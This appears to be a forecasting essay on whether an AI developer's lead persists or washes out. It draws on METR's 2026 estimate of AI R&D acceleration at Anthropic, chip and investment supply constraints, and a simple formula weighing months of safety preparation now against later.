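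Anthropic's later models are a better test than Opus 4.7. In November 2026, a pseudonymous forum user used an AI model to redraw METR's chart of Anthropic's scores (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026). A jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before matched the scores well. The figure was 1.69 if the steeper slope began ten weeks after an early version of the model. On either fit, progress was faster after the jump than before it, whereas a wash-out requires slower progress.

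The less capable Opus models were meanwhile improving by about 35 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the largest models. dprkay suspects that Anthropic trained the Opus models partly on Mythos's answers. If so, the earlier series moved up towards the jump. This informal analysis uses a few scores with wide error bars, and dprkay accepts that the true scores might lie on a single straight line.

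### The acceleration at Anthropic

Claude Fable 5.2's record score of 174 in November 2026 was six points above Epoch AI's trend line, or about five months ahead of it. The score was also at the top of the 90% range for the next record-holder, a limit that a model has about a 5% chance of exceeding if the old trend still holds. The frontier had been about two months behind the line on September 1, so it gained more than seven months on the trend in ten weeks.

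METR had much more information about Anthropic. Its staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a speedup of around 1.3 or 3 times.

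METR's main estimate is a 1.9-fold speedup (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), based on Anthropic's version of the ECI. If that pace held for a year, Anthropic would be about eleven months ahead of its own earlier trend. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give speedups from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold.

The estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other developers' models. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent acceleration is a measurement error.

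According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the public models alone could fit a single step at Mythos with no other change of pace. Progress would then follow a line parallel to the earlier trend, as full persistence predicts. The unreleased internal models do not fit that pattern, and including the most recent ones raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9. Someone with only the public scores could therefore have mistaken a steeper line for a parallel one.

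METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI systems doing AI research, but describes this figure as very uncertain. It believes other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the faster trend began, which fits Anthropic's statement that people, not AI, made the advances behind Mythos Preview. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

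Outsiders can't check how METR reached the 80% figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, which Anthropic removed to avoid helping other developers. METR could say what kinds of evidence were missing and was free to publish its main conclusions. It also acknowledges that much of the removed evidence has several plausible interpretations.

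Anthropic's safety policy has a related threshold. Progress counts as dramatically accelerated if it is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that Anthropic has already met it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

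All these estimates assume that benchmark scores rise in step with useful ability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons inferred from the ECI with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's data suggested and 41 times as long as Google's data suggested. A constant error of that size would not affect the estimated rate of progress. But Naam also found that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted, so the ECI may overstate the recent acceleration as well as the level of useful ability.

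In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, not even the two with the highest ECI scores. The test covers one point in time, so it is evidence about what a high ECI score means but not about whether progress has sped up.

### Whether compute will slow progress again

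In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, who writes for the research group Forethought, examines what METR's findings imply about compute. He breaks the feedback loop into three steps. More capable AI does more research work, more research work adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. Compute could interrupt the second step, because researchers need chips to test their ideas.

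On a strong bottleneck view, progress depends on whichever input is growing more slowly. If AI systems did four times as much research work while compute stayed on its old schedule, progress would hardly speed up. Davidson argues that METR's results rule this view out. Research work accelerated at Anthropic and compute did not, yet progress roughly doubled in speed. This counts against the most rigid version of the model in which compute limits the speed of progress.

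It does not rule out a later bottleneck, which Davidson always considered the most plausible kind. When AI help first arrives, a company may have many ways to save compute, such as checking code before an expensive run or choosing experiments more carefully, but it may eventually use them up. The frontier would then keep its gains but return to a slower pace.

Anthropic's own estimates from April 2026 show how surprising a doubling is. In an informal poll of its technical staff, the average answer was that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Anthropic calculated that a gain of this size would not double the pace of progress, and that doubling it would take roughly ten times as much, or about a 40-fold gain. Suppose the relation has a constant exponent a:

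pace of progress = productivityᵃ

Then 40ᵃ = 2, so a is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain in productivity makes progress only 1.3 times as fast. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, it made progress 1.8 times as fast, which would take about a 23-fold gain in productivity. Either AI became far more helpful within half a year, compute limits progress less than Anthropic thought, or progress did not double. If progress was only 1.3 times as fast, the low end of METR's range, a threefold gain would be enough, and Anthropic's April estimate could still be right.

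OpenAI's data give some support to the idea of a bottleneck. In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, forum user Grendel1209 (2026) points out that OpenAI's researchers have used AI coding tools much more since July, while the number of experiments per researcher has nearly levelled off. If the two companies use similar tools in similar ways, OpenAI should have sped up about as much as Anthropic. The data don't settle the matter, because researchers could make faster progress by choosing better experiments rather than running more of them.

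Methods that work only at large scale could also slow progress, since a company would need ever larger training runs to benefit from new ones. Davidson first treated this as an open possibility, then examined it in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026). Past estimates of algorithmic progress may include gains that came only because training runs grew. Davidson expects the error to be small if companies measure their methods every few months, because compute grows little between measurements. That expectation rests on a guess about how companies measure progress, and Davidson asks them to publish the data that would test it.

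Davidson therefore came to think it much more likely that AI will soon automate all AI research, but only moderately more likely that progress will then keep accelerating without more compute. Even without that continued acceleration, Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast. If so, progress would not soon return to its earlier trend.

### One company's break or the field's

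After METR published its assessment, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggested in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the change at Anthropic may be the same one OpenAI went through in 2024. When reasoning models appeared, the frontier's pace roughly doubled because OpenAI's did, and OpenAI's models then led for a while. Anthropic's pace also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. On this reading, Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

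Epoch AI's scores fit this description. Anthropic's best score rose from 126.5 with Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to 146.9 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, or about 13 points a year. It then rose about 24 points a year, reaching 174 with Claude Fable 5.2. The ratio of the two rates is close to METR's factor of 1.9, even though Epoch's scores here cover only public models.

If nostalgebraist is right, the speedup that METR attributes to AI assistance had a different cause and was a shift across the whole field that reached companies at different times. But a late start is a better explanation for Anthropic catching up than for Anthropic now improving faster than OpenAI. Nostalgebraist answers that Anthropic was already a little faster before its pace doubled.

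The frontier can steepen even when no company changes its pace. Suppose one developer gains 16 points a year and another, which starts behind, gains 24. The frontier rises by 16 points a year until the second developer takes the lead, and by 24 afterwards. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd describes a similar effect in revenue. OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so total revenue growth moved towards tenfold as Anthropic's share increased.

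In the two-developer example, the frontier would rise by 16 points a year without the faster company, and that company's effect would grow for as long as it stayed ahead. If Anthropic has only recently reached a pace that OpenAI already had, its effect should be much smaller, because OpenAI would keep the frontier nearly as high without it. OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, supports this second possibility, since it came out about a week after Claude Fable 5.2 and has roughly the same ECI score.

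OpenAI's best score has risen by about 12 points since GPT-5.5 Pro in April, or roughly 20 points a year, compared with about 16 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5.5 Pro. OpenAI has sped up again, but by much less than the doubling that METR found at Anthropic. METR examined only Anthropic's internal data, so it couldn't tell whether OpenAI's unreleased models have pulled further ahead.

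## Whether one developer's success changes chip supply and investment

In the earlier models, a gain lasts only to the extent that it makes chips and money arrive sooner. In the two-rate model, this response is the rate s. Because time horizons have so far grown in proportion to compute, even a modest response would change when later milestones are reached.

### From a popular model to more chips

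A popular model attracts customers and investors, and the developer spends their money renting or buying chips. Cloud companies respond by building data centres, and chip designers order more from manufacturers. The manufacturers expand their factories last, once they are confident that demand will continue.

The early steps can be very quick. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users two months after its launch. The later steps take much longer because they involve construction. Epoch AI estimated how the delay grows with the amount a developer invests in compute:

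| What the developer needs | Investment at which it becomes necessary | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Tens of thousands of its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
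| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Determined companies can beat these figures. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. Power plants are harder to speed up. Large plants in the United States have historically taken two to six years to build, and Epoch AI chose the low end because strong demand from AI companies might remove some of the usual obstacles.

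A long delay doesn't by itself erase a gain. If a success leads a manufacturer to start a factory six months sooner, the factory opens six months sooner, even if it takes four years to build. But until it opens, the field has only the chips from the old schedule, and the gain fades. With the half-life of 1.5 years used earlier, a six-month gain shrinks to 2.4 months after two years. If the field's compute then moves six months ahead of its old schedule, the gain grows back to about 4.6 months by the end of the fourth year. So anyone who expects dangerous AI within two years can largely ignore new factories and focus on chips that already exist or are on order.

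Epoch AI also expects investors to increase their spending in steps. They might pay for ten times as much compute, wait to see what it earns, and only then decide on the next tenfold increase. When OpenAI's Sam Altman sought $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief. If investors wait for results, an early success brings forward their next decision and every later decision that depends on it. The amount of compute would then depend on AI's progress, as people who expect persistence assume.

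Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. If OpenAI's compute kept growing on trend, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to about 2035.

### Taking chips from other buyers

While chip output is fixed, a developer can expand only by using chips that would otherwise have gone to someone else. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of its successor from xAI for up to $15 billion a year. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Colossus 1 has the computing power of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips, close to half of what xAI was using at the end of 2025. The deal moved compute from one frontier developer to another without adding any. It may add some later, because xAI is greatly expanding its other site and now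 has Anthropic's rent to help pay for it.

By May, the hourly price of using an AI chip had also risen about 30% since the start of the year, and Epoch AI considers Anthropic and OpenAI the most likely cause.

A successful developer can also take chips from buyers who aren't its rivals. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta probably had less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The rest ran recommendation systems, smaller developers' models and many other things. Moving chips from these uses to a frontier developer increases the computing power available for frontier research, even if the world's total doesn't change. This weakens the argument that one company's purchases merely leave its rivals with less.

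This source of chips will run out. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15–20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies start with a combined 20% share and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute can hardly grow faster than chip production.

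Buyers also compete for the parts of a chip. An AI chip combines logic, which does the calculations, with high-bandwidth memory, which supplies the data. Manufacturers join the two in a process called advanced packaging. Epoch AI found that the four largest AI chip designers took more than 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. They can get more logic by outbidding the makers of phones and computers, but to get more packaging or memory they mostly have to outbid each other.

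### How shortages lead to new capacity

Packaging held back chip production in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC eased the shortage by expanding its packaging capacity roughly fivefold, from about 13,000–16,000 wafers (the silicon discs that hold the chips) a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later.

Memory then became the main constraint. All three major suppliers have effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines and equipment at one of the suppliers, SK Hynix. Such offers would achieve little if construction speed were the only limit, so they suggest that manufacturers also hesitate to risk their own money. A developer's success can make that investment look less risky.

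Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that TSMC announced in January 2026 that it would spend up to $56 billion on new capacity that year, and that customers kept asking for more. But when manufacturers are already expanding as fast as they are willing to risk, another success by an AI developer may only lengthen the queue for chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that demand for AI output was growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce it was growing 3.4-fold.

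Benedict Evans' *Ways to think about token pricing* attributes the computing shortage of early 2026 to sudden success in essentially one use, software development. So a few companies' coding products were apparently enough to tighten the whole market. Evans expects the shortage to pass because at least a trillion dollars of data centre spending is on the way. The new capacity is weaker evidence that the coding products' success increased investment, since a data centre opening in late 2026 usually needed a decision in 2024 or 2025, before the boom in coding tools.

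Even a sudden increase in supply can have earlier causes. Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips, doubled the computing power it shipped from one quarter of 2026 to the next, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Manufacturers start making a chip's logic about 16 weeks before the chip ships, so much of this increase was already in production when the spring shortage became obvious.

### The 2023 dispute over ChatGPT

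In 2023, Christiano and a critic of early RLHF research tried to estimate how much investment ChatGPT had added. The critic treated ChatGPT as equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it had started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation.

Christiano asked the critic how much money was going into AI altogether. The critic guessed $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023, including large companies' internal spending. The critic also guessed that this total could vary by about half from year to year, and that products and their popularity explained around half of that variation. By these estimates, products like ChatGPT could explain $50 billion to $125 billion, so $10 billion seemed modest.

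Christiano was probably willing to accept $10 billion on such a broad definition because it was only 2–5% of the total. He guessed that an increase of this size would bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. Overall, he thought not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks.

The critic replied that this $10 billion would do perhaps three to five times as much as ordinary AI investment, because a good part of it would go to work aimed directly at advanced AI. The critic also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse. After UBS published its estimate of ChatGPT's users, the critic raised the estimated impact by half.

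The size of the effect depends heavily on that weighting. If AI investment grows by 70% a year, a lasting increase of 2–5% puts it two to five weeks ahead of where it would have been. With the critic's weighting, the increase is worth 6–25%, which puts it about six weeks to five months ahead. Neither of them had data on how much more a dollar spent on frontier research matters than a dollar spent on, say, self-driving cars.

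### What followed ChatGPT

Chip purchases then rose much more than 5%. Nvidia's AI sales more than quadrupled in 2023 and have since grown about 70% a year. Additions to AI computing capacity also grew about sixfold in 2023 and have grown 2.5-fold a year since.

If additions would have grown 2.5-fold in 2023 as well had OpenAI held ChatGPT back, they ended the year 2.4 times as high as they would have been, a level they would otherwise have reached almost a year later. Bringing the chip schedule forward by four weeks, the top of Christiano's range, takes only about 7% more chips. He was estimating when advanced AI would arrive, which depends on more than chips, but it would be hard to reconcile bringing compute forward by almost a year with bringing AI forward by only four weeks.

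The surge came soon after ChatGPT, but Epoch AI describes it as following GPT-4 as well, with Nvidia's new H100 leading the growth. Nvidia had announced the H100 in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT. If spending rose fourfold and computing power sixfold, each dollar bought about 1.5 times as much computing power, and that improvement would have come without ChatGPT. The rest of the surge was extra spending, though some customers would have spent more on such a good chip anyway.

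OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 when it released ChatGPT, and released GPT-4 three and a half months later. If GPT-4 would have set off the same boom by itself, ChatGPT brought the boom forward by three and a half months at most. OpenAI would deserve credit for a larger speedup, because it built both. How much larger depends on how soon a chatbot from Anthropic, Google or Character.AI would have caused similar excitement.

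Capital spending, which pays for buildings and equipment, helps show where the money came from. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* found that spending by five of the largest cloud and internet companies has grown by about 70% a year since March 2023, to nearly half a trillion dollars in 2025. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* found a similar increase for four of them, from $251 billion in 2024 to $416 billion in 2025.

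These budgets grew quickly, but not nearly as fast as Nvidia's AI sales in 2023. The comparison is rough because Nvidia also had other customers, but the companies probably paid for many of the first chips with money they would have spent on other equipment. A company can redirect its budget within months, which would explain why purchases rose so fast. But once most of the budget goes to AI, purchases can grow only as fast as the budget.

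Most of the chips went to companies other than OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, but it used only 10–15% of the world's total. To the extent that ChatGPT caused the boom, it gave OpenAI's rivals more computing power too.

Since 2024 no single success, including the first reasoning models, has visibly changed the growth of computing capacity. Growth may have slowed a little, but the slowdown isn't statistically significant and could be a lull between generations of chips. This smooth growth could mean that individual successes no longer affect supply. It could also mean that investors needed a steady run of successes to keep raising their spending by 70% a year, and would have raised it later if the successes had come later.

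### How much of Anthropic's money was new to AI

Anthropic's growth in 2026 is a more recent test. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of the year and, as SiliconANGLE reports, passed $65 billion at the end of July. In the first half of the year, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, more than half its revenue of $16.3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Josh You of Epoch AI, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts compute spending in the third quarter alone at nearly $10 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

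Without Anthropic, some of its customers would have paid OpenAI or Google instead. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, much more slowly than before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links the slowdown partly to unpopular Claude models and a strong new model from OpenAI, so customers can evidently switch between the two companies. But Anthropic more than tripled its revenue in one quarter while OpenAI's coding products were also doing well, so the whole market must have been growing. Without Anthropic, companies might have adopted coding agents some months later, and much of the revenue would then have gone to OpenAI.

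The stock offering raises the same question about investors. The Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that Anthropic went public on November 19 with 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion. Not all of that went to Anthropic, because existing shareholders were also selling and would keep the proceeds from their own shares, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

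Anthropic already had plenty of cash before the offering. By Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, it had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. The new money may matter more as a guarantee that Anthropic can pay for the compute it has committed to buy. Mowshowitz puts those commitments at roughly $800 billion, while *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) highlights a figure of $441 billion. A cloud company that trusts Anthropic to honour a long contract can start building years before Anthropic pays the full price. The offering could therefore bring data centres forward even if Anthropic doesn't spend the proceeds for a while.

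Rivals had no trouble raising money in the same year. OpenAI raised $122 billion in one round (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), and Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own AI infrastructure (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026). SpaceX, which now owns xAI, went public in June. Investors who wanted shares in an AI company had other choices, so some of Anthropic's $81 billion would probably have gone to its rivals otherwise.

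Money from Anthropic's earlier backers was even less likely to be new to the field. They include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia (Fortune, 2026), which would have spent heavily on AI without Anthropic. Part of their investment also returns to them when Anthropic rents their data centres or buys time on their chips.

The world's capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. By a rough calculation, if the whole $81 billion was new to AI and Anthropic spent it on compute within a year, spending would be about 8% higher, a level it would otherwise have reached less than two months later. If only a quarter was new, spending would be about two weeks ahead of its old path. Once the money was spent, spending would fall back to that path unless more new money followed.

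At the recent growth rate, the five companies in Epoch AI's capital-spending data would spend $770 billion in 2026, though their own statements and analysts' forecasts pointed to less. At the start of June, Bogaart and colleagues reported that spending was on track with Epoch AI's earlier projection. Total spending therefore did not rise above its old trend during Anthropic's fastest growth, though it may have exceeded what many people expected, possibly because of strong demand for AI agents. However, the totals don't separate Anthropic's part from OpenAI's or Google's, and data centres ordered because of that demand would mostly appear in later spending.

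Investors' reactions may matter more from now on. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes an estimate that the largest cloud companies' capital spending would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Further growth in spending would then depend increasingly on borrowing and selling shares. Calcalist's *The trillion-dollar AI buildout is creating a cash crunch* describes even the richest technology companies as scrambling for finance. In such a market, Anthropic's offering could have used up money that its rivals needed, or its success could have persuaded more investors to invest in AI. OpenAI's own offering, which Parekh (2026) expects in 2027, may give some indication of which effect was stronger.

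## What each view implies for a developer's net effect on risk

A developer that speeds up AI leaves the world less time to prepare for dangerous systems. If the acceleration washes out, the world gets that time back later, when AI is more capable. Someone who thinks preparation is most valuable then may regard a temporary acceleration as harmless, or even useful.

### Putting a value on the months

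In the earlier example, a developer reaches a capability in December 2026 instead of June 2027, so the field spends six fewer months with roughly today's AI. If half of that gain persists, the field then needs 34 months instead of 31 to reach the harder milestone, so it spends three more months with more advanced systems. In general, a gain of m months with persistence φ (phi) cuts the time spent with roughly today's AI by m months and adds (1 − φ)m months with more advanced systems.

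Let v_now be the amount by which one more month at today's level of AI would reduce the probability of catastrophe, and let v_late be the same for a month at a later, more capable level. Then:

net cost = m · [v_now − (1 − φ) · v_late]

A positive result means that the developer raises the risk. The two terms cancel when

v_late / v_now = 1 / (1 − φ)

| Persistence (φ) | Value of a late month, in present months, at which the developer breaks even |
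|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 1 | Never |

Christiano described the case φ = 0.5 in 2023. A world that loses a year now and later gets back half a year breaks even if later years are twice as valuable as current ones.

The next table gives the net increase in catastrophe risk, in percentage points, from a six-month gain in AI progress, assuming that a month of preparation now lowers the risk by 0.1 points. All the values are invented, because nobody has measured how much a month of preparation lowers the risk.

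| Persistence (φ) | v_late = 0.1 | v_late = 0.2 | v_late = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.9 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.6 | −2.4 |

Surprisingly, the negative numbers imply that a developer can make the world safer by getting ahead, without doing any safety work. This requires that its gain fades and that late months are worth more than present ones.

The formula also gives earlier AI no value of its own. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, considering the interests of people alive today, mostly favours moving fast. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Anyone who agrees with Bostrom would subtract the benefit of getting advanced AI φm months sooner, which is zero if the gain washes out completely.

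### Whether later time is worth more

Christiano thought late months were worth more than present ones because people invest more in safety as the danger gets closer, and because safety research becomes much more useful. He judged most of the safety community's work in 2023 to be at most a tenth as valuable as work done close to a catastrophe, though he thought the average difference was smaller. If late months were worth ten times as much as present ones, any gain with a persistence below 0.9 would reduce risk. But Christiano believed that faster progress in 2023 was probably harmful, which, at a persistence of 0.5, implies that he valued late months at less than twice as much as present ones.

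He also thought that faster progress had helped until around GPT-3 and had done harm since. Conjecture agreed that the effect had switched from good to bad but placed the switch nearer GPT-2. The formula gives the same pattern if v_now rises as danger approaches. An acceleration in 2010 removed months when almost nobody was working on AI safety, whereas one today removes months when many researchers are. Karnofsky likewise told 80,000 Hours that each month of a slowdown ten or twenty years ago would have been less valuable, because he doubts people would have done much with the time.

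Christiano was not confident about when the sign changed. He thought it fairly likely that he would later conclude that good safety work had begun only once researchers could study the risks in real systems. In that case, faster progress in 2023 would have been useful.

Late months could be very valuable, mainly because AI could do much of the safety research itself. According to the 80,000 Hours summary of Karnofsky's view, even a few months with roughly human-level AI could produce "millions of person-years" of work. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a plan that relies on the same idea. In this plan, a responsible company that leads its rivals by one to twelve months keeps improving its models until they are just capable enough to take over AI research and safety work. It then pauses and uses most of its lead to make them trustworthy. It waits until then to pause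 because the later it slows down, the more its AI systems can speed up safety research.

A commenter under Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* doubted that an environment with an automatic source of ideas would be better for safety work. The commenter argued that reckless developers could use it too, and trusted an AI's output less the more advanced the AI was. The objection is strong where people can't easily check the AI's work. If researchers need a month to verify what an AI produces in a day, their speed still limits progress on safety.

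### Why a wash-out helps less than a pause

A month returned by a wash-out is probably worth less than a month of the deliberate pause in the roadmap's plan. A company that pauses deliberately can move its chips and AI workers from capabilities to safety. During the slowdown after an early advance, companies are still trying to improve their models as fast as they can, so a safety team that wants to run thousands of AI researchers has to compete with that work for scarce chips.

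Companies may not use the extra time well. The roadmap expects that in practice they will raise capabilities too quickly, past the points where its plan would have them stop. A government could still use the extra months to pass a law, and outside researchers could study the models already on sale. But v_late depends on what people would actually do with the time, and a company that hopes to benefit from a high v_late has some influence over that.

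Extra months with capable systems also give people more time to misuse them. Suppose that a late month of safety work reduces risk by 0.2 points, but an extra month of exposure to powerful AI adds 0.1. A late month then reduces risk by only 0.1 points on net. With full wash-out, the six-month gain leaves risk unchanged instead of reducing it by 0.6 points. If exposure adds more than 0.1 points a month, the developer raises risk even though the most dangerous system arrives on the same date.

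### How much time is left

In the wash-out model, the lost months come back gradually. With a half-life of 18 months, half of them return within the first 18 months. If a month becomes more valuable only as danger approaches, many of the returned months are worth little more than those lost.

The following table allows for this. It assumes that the gain is six months and that the value of a month rises linearly from 0.1 percentage points now to 0.2 when dangerous AI arrives. Either the gain washes out with the half-life of 1.5 years, or half of it persists under the two-rate model with p = s = 0.46. The entries are approximate net increases in risk, in percentage points.

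| View | Danger in 1 year | In 3 years | In 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gain washes out | 0.28 | −0.02 | −0.12 |
| Half of it persists | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| All of it persists | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The simple formula gave a benefit of 0.6 points for a complete wash-out, but here the largest benefit is 0.12, even with ten years for the gain to fade. If half the gain persists, the developer no longer breaks even. To get the full benefit, the world would have to recover all its lost months just before the danger. Using up an overhang, such as neglected work on agents, comes closest to this because it slows the late rush.

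When danger is only a year away, much of the acceleration has no time to wash out, so even someone who expects it to wash out eventually should count it as harmful. Investors' reactions also matter less, because extra money has little time to become chips. A lasting increase in the pace of progress does less damage too, because it has less time to accumulate. If a developer's success made the whole field 5% faster, a milestone one year away would arrive about half a month sooner, and one ten years away would arrive almost six months sooner.

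Many current forecasts fall within the period when this matters. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tracks when an *automated coder* is expected to arrive, meaning AI so useful for programming that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028.

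*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a simpler calculation. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the speedup beyond normal human pace doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speedup of 20 times. This extra speedup must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, putting the automated coder in the spring of 2028. Kokotajlo also compared events with the group's *AI 2027* scenario. At 75% of the scenario's pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. Brendan, another of the forecasters, was more cautious and gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030.

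These forecasts assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. A catastrophic system might also come years after an automated coder. *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, expects AI with a broad range of human-level abilities within two to three years.

Others expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) much later. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) describes a survey in which experts and practised forecasters gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, defined as AI that beats the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work for no more than five times the cost of a person. If they are right and research compute keeps growing quickly, a gain that washes out would have almost disappeared by then. A gain that persists would still bring AGI forward by six months.

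Recent experience is a reason to take the early dates seriously. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that practised forecasters had underestimated progress most over the previous 18 months, and that experts had also expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and six to 18 months would have been a better forecast for events they predicted within six. Stretching Hassabis's forecast in the same proportion gives two to nine years, although the accuracy of short-term predictions is weak evidence about such long ones. Some threats are even closer than these forecasts suggest, since AI can already break into widely used software.

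### Whether leaving would undo the harm of entering

The same formula applies to a developer that withdraws or pauses. A delay of m months adds m months at today's level of AI. If the field later makes up (1 − φ)m months of the delay, it loses that many months at a more advanced level. The reduction in risk is again m · [v_now − (1 − φ) · v_late]. If the field makes up the whole delay (φ = 0) and late months are worth twice as much as present ones, a six-month pause now would raise risk by 0.6 points.

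A developer may say that entering the race did little harm because the field would soon have reached the same point anyway. By the same reasoning, its withdrawal would buy little time, so it can't also claim that its willingness to pause today is a large contribution to safety unless it can explain the difference. Likewise, critics who call a developer's research useless because its gains wash out can't assume that those gains fully persist when they assess the harm it does.

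A similar dispute arose over credit for RLHF. A commenter under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued that if others would have developed it anyway, Christiano's work on it had no net effect, and that if they would not have, the work did harm by advancing capabilities. Christiano replied that doing something sooner and in a different way matters, and that this is the main effect of most work in science and engineering. He added that the size of any harm matters when weighing it against the benefit. His reply rejects the choice between no effect and pure harm, but it also means that a developer who takes credit for producing a safety method months earlier must also count the months by which that method speeds up AI.

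A developer's exit might, though, slow progress by less than its entry sped it up. Rivals would still know the methods it had published and the market it had revealed, and its staff and chips would become available to them. Karnofsky expects most of any slowdown to come from safety-minded people who stop working on capabilities altogether. These points concern the length of the initial delay, which could be short even if all of it persists.

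The value of a month may also have changed since the developer entered. Suppose a company brought the field forward by four months in 2021, when a month was worth 0.02 points of risk, and could delay it by only one month today, when a month is worth 0.1. If both effects persist fully, entering added 0.08 points of risk and leaving would remove 0.1. The company's small effect on timing today would therefore not make withdrawal pointless.

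The effect of a later pause also has less time to fade before dangerous AI arrives. If the effect has a half-life of 1.5 years, 86% of a delay that begins four months before dangerous AI arrives will remain when that AI arrives. So a developer can consistently argue that its early acceleration will fade and that most of the delay from a late pause would remain. But a company that pauses alone can hold back the frontier only until its rivals catch up, so it can't gain more time than its lead.

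A leader that pauses loses less of its lead if its rivals depend on its work. The roadmap considers a case in which the leader has poor security and Chinese progress comes mostly from leaked American models and methods. If the leader slows down early, its followers slow down too, and it loses almost none of its lead. But in that case, the leader's earlier progress had also been speeding up everyone else.

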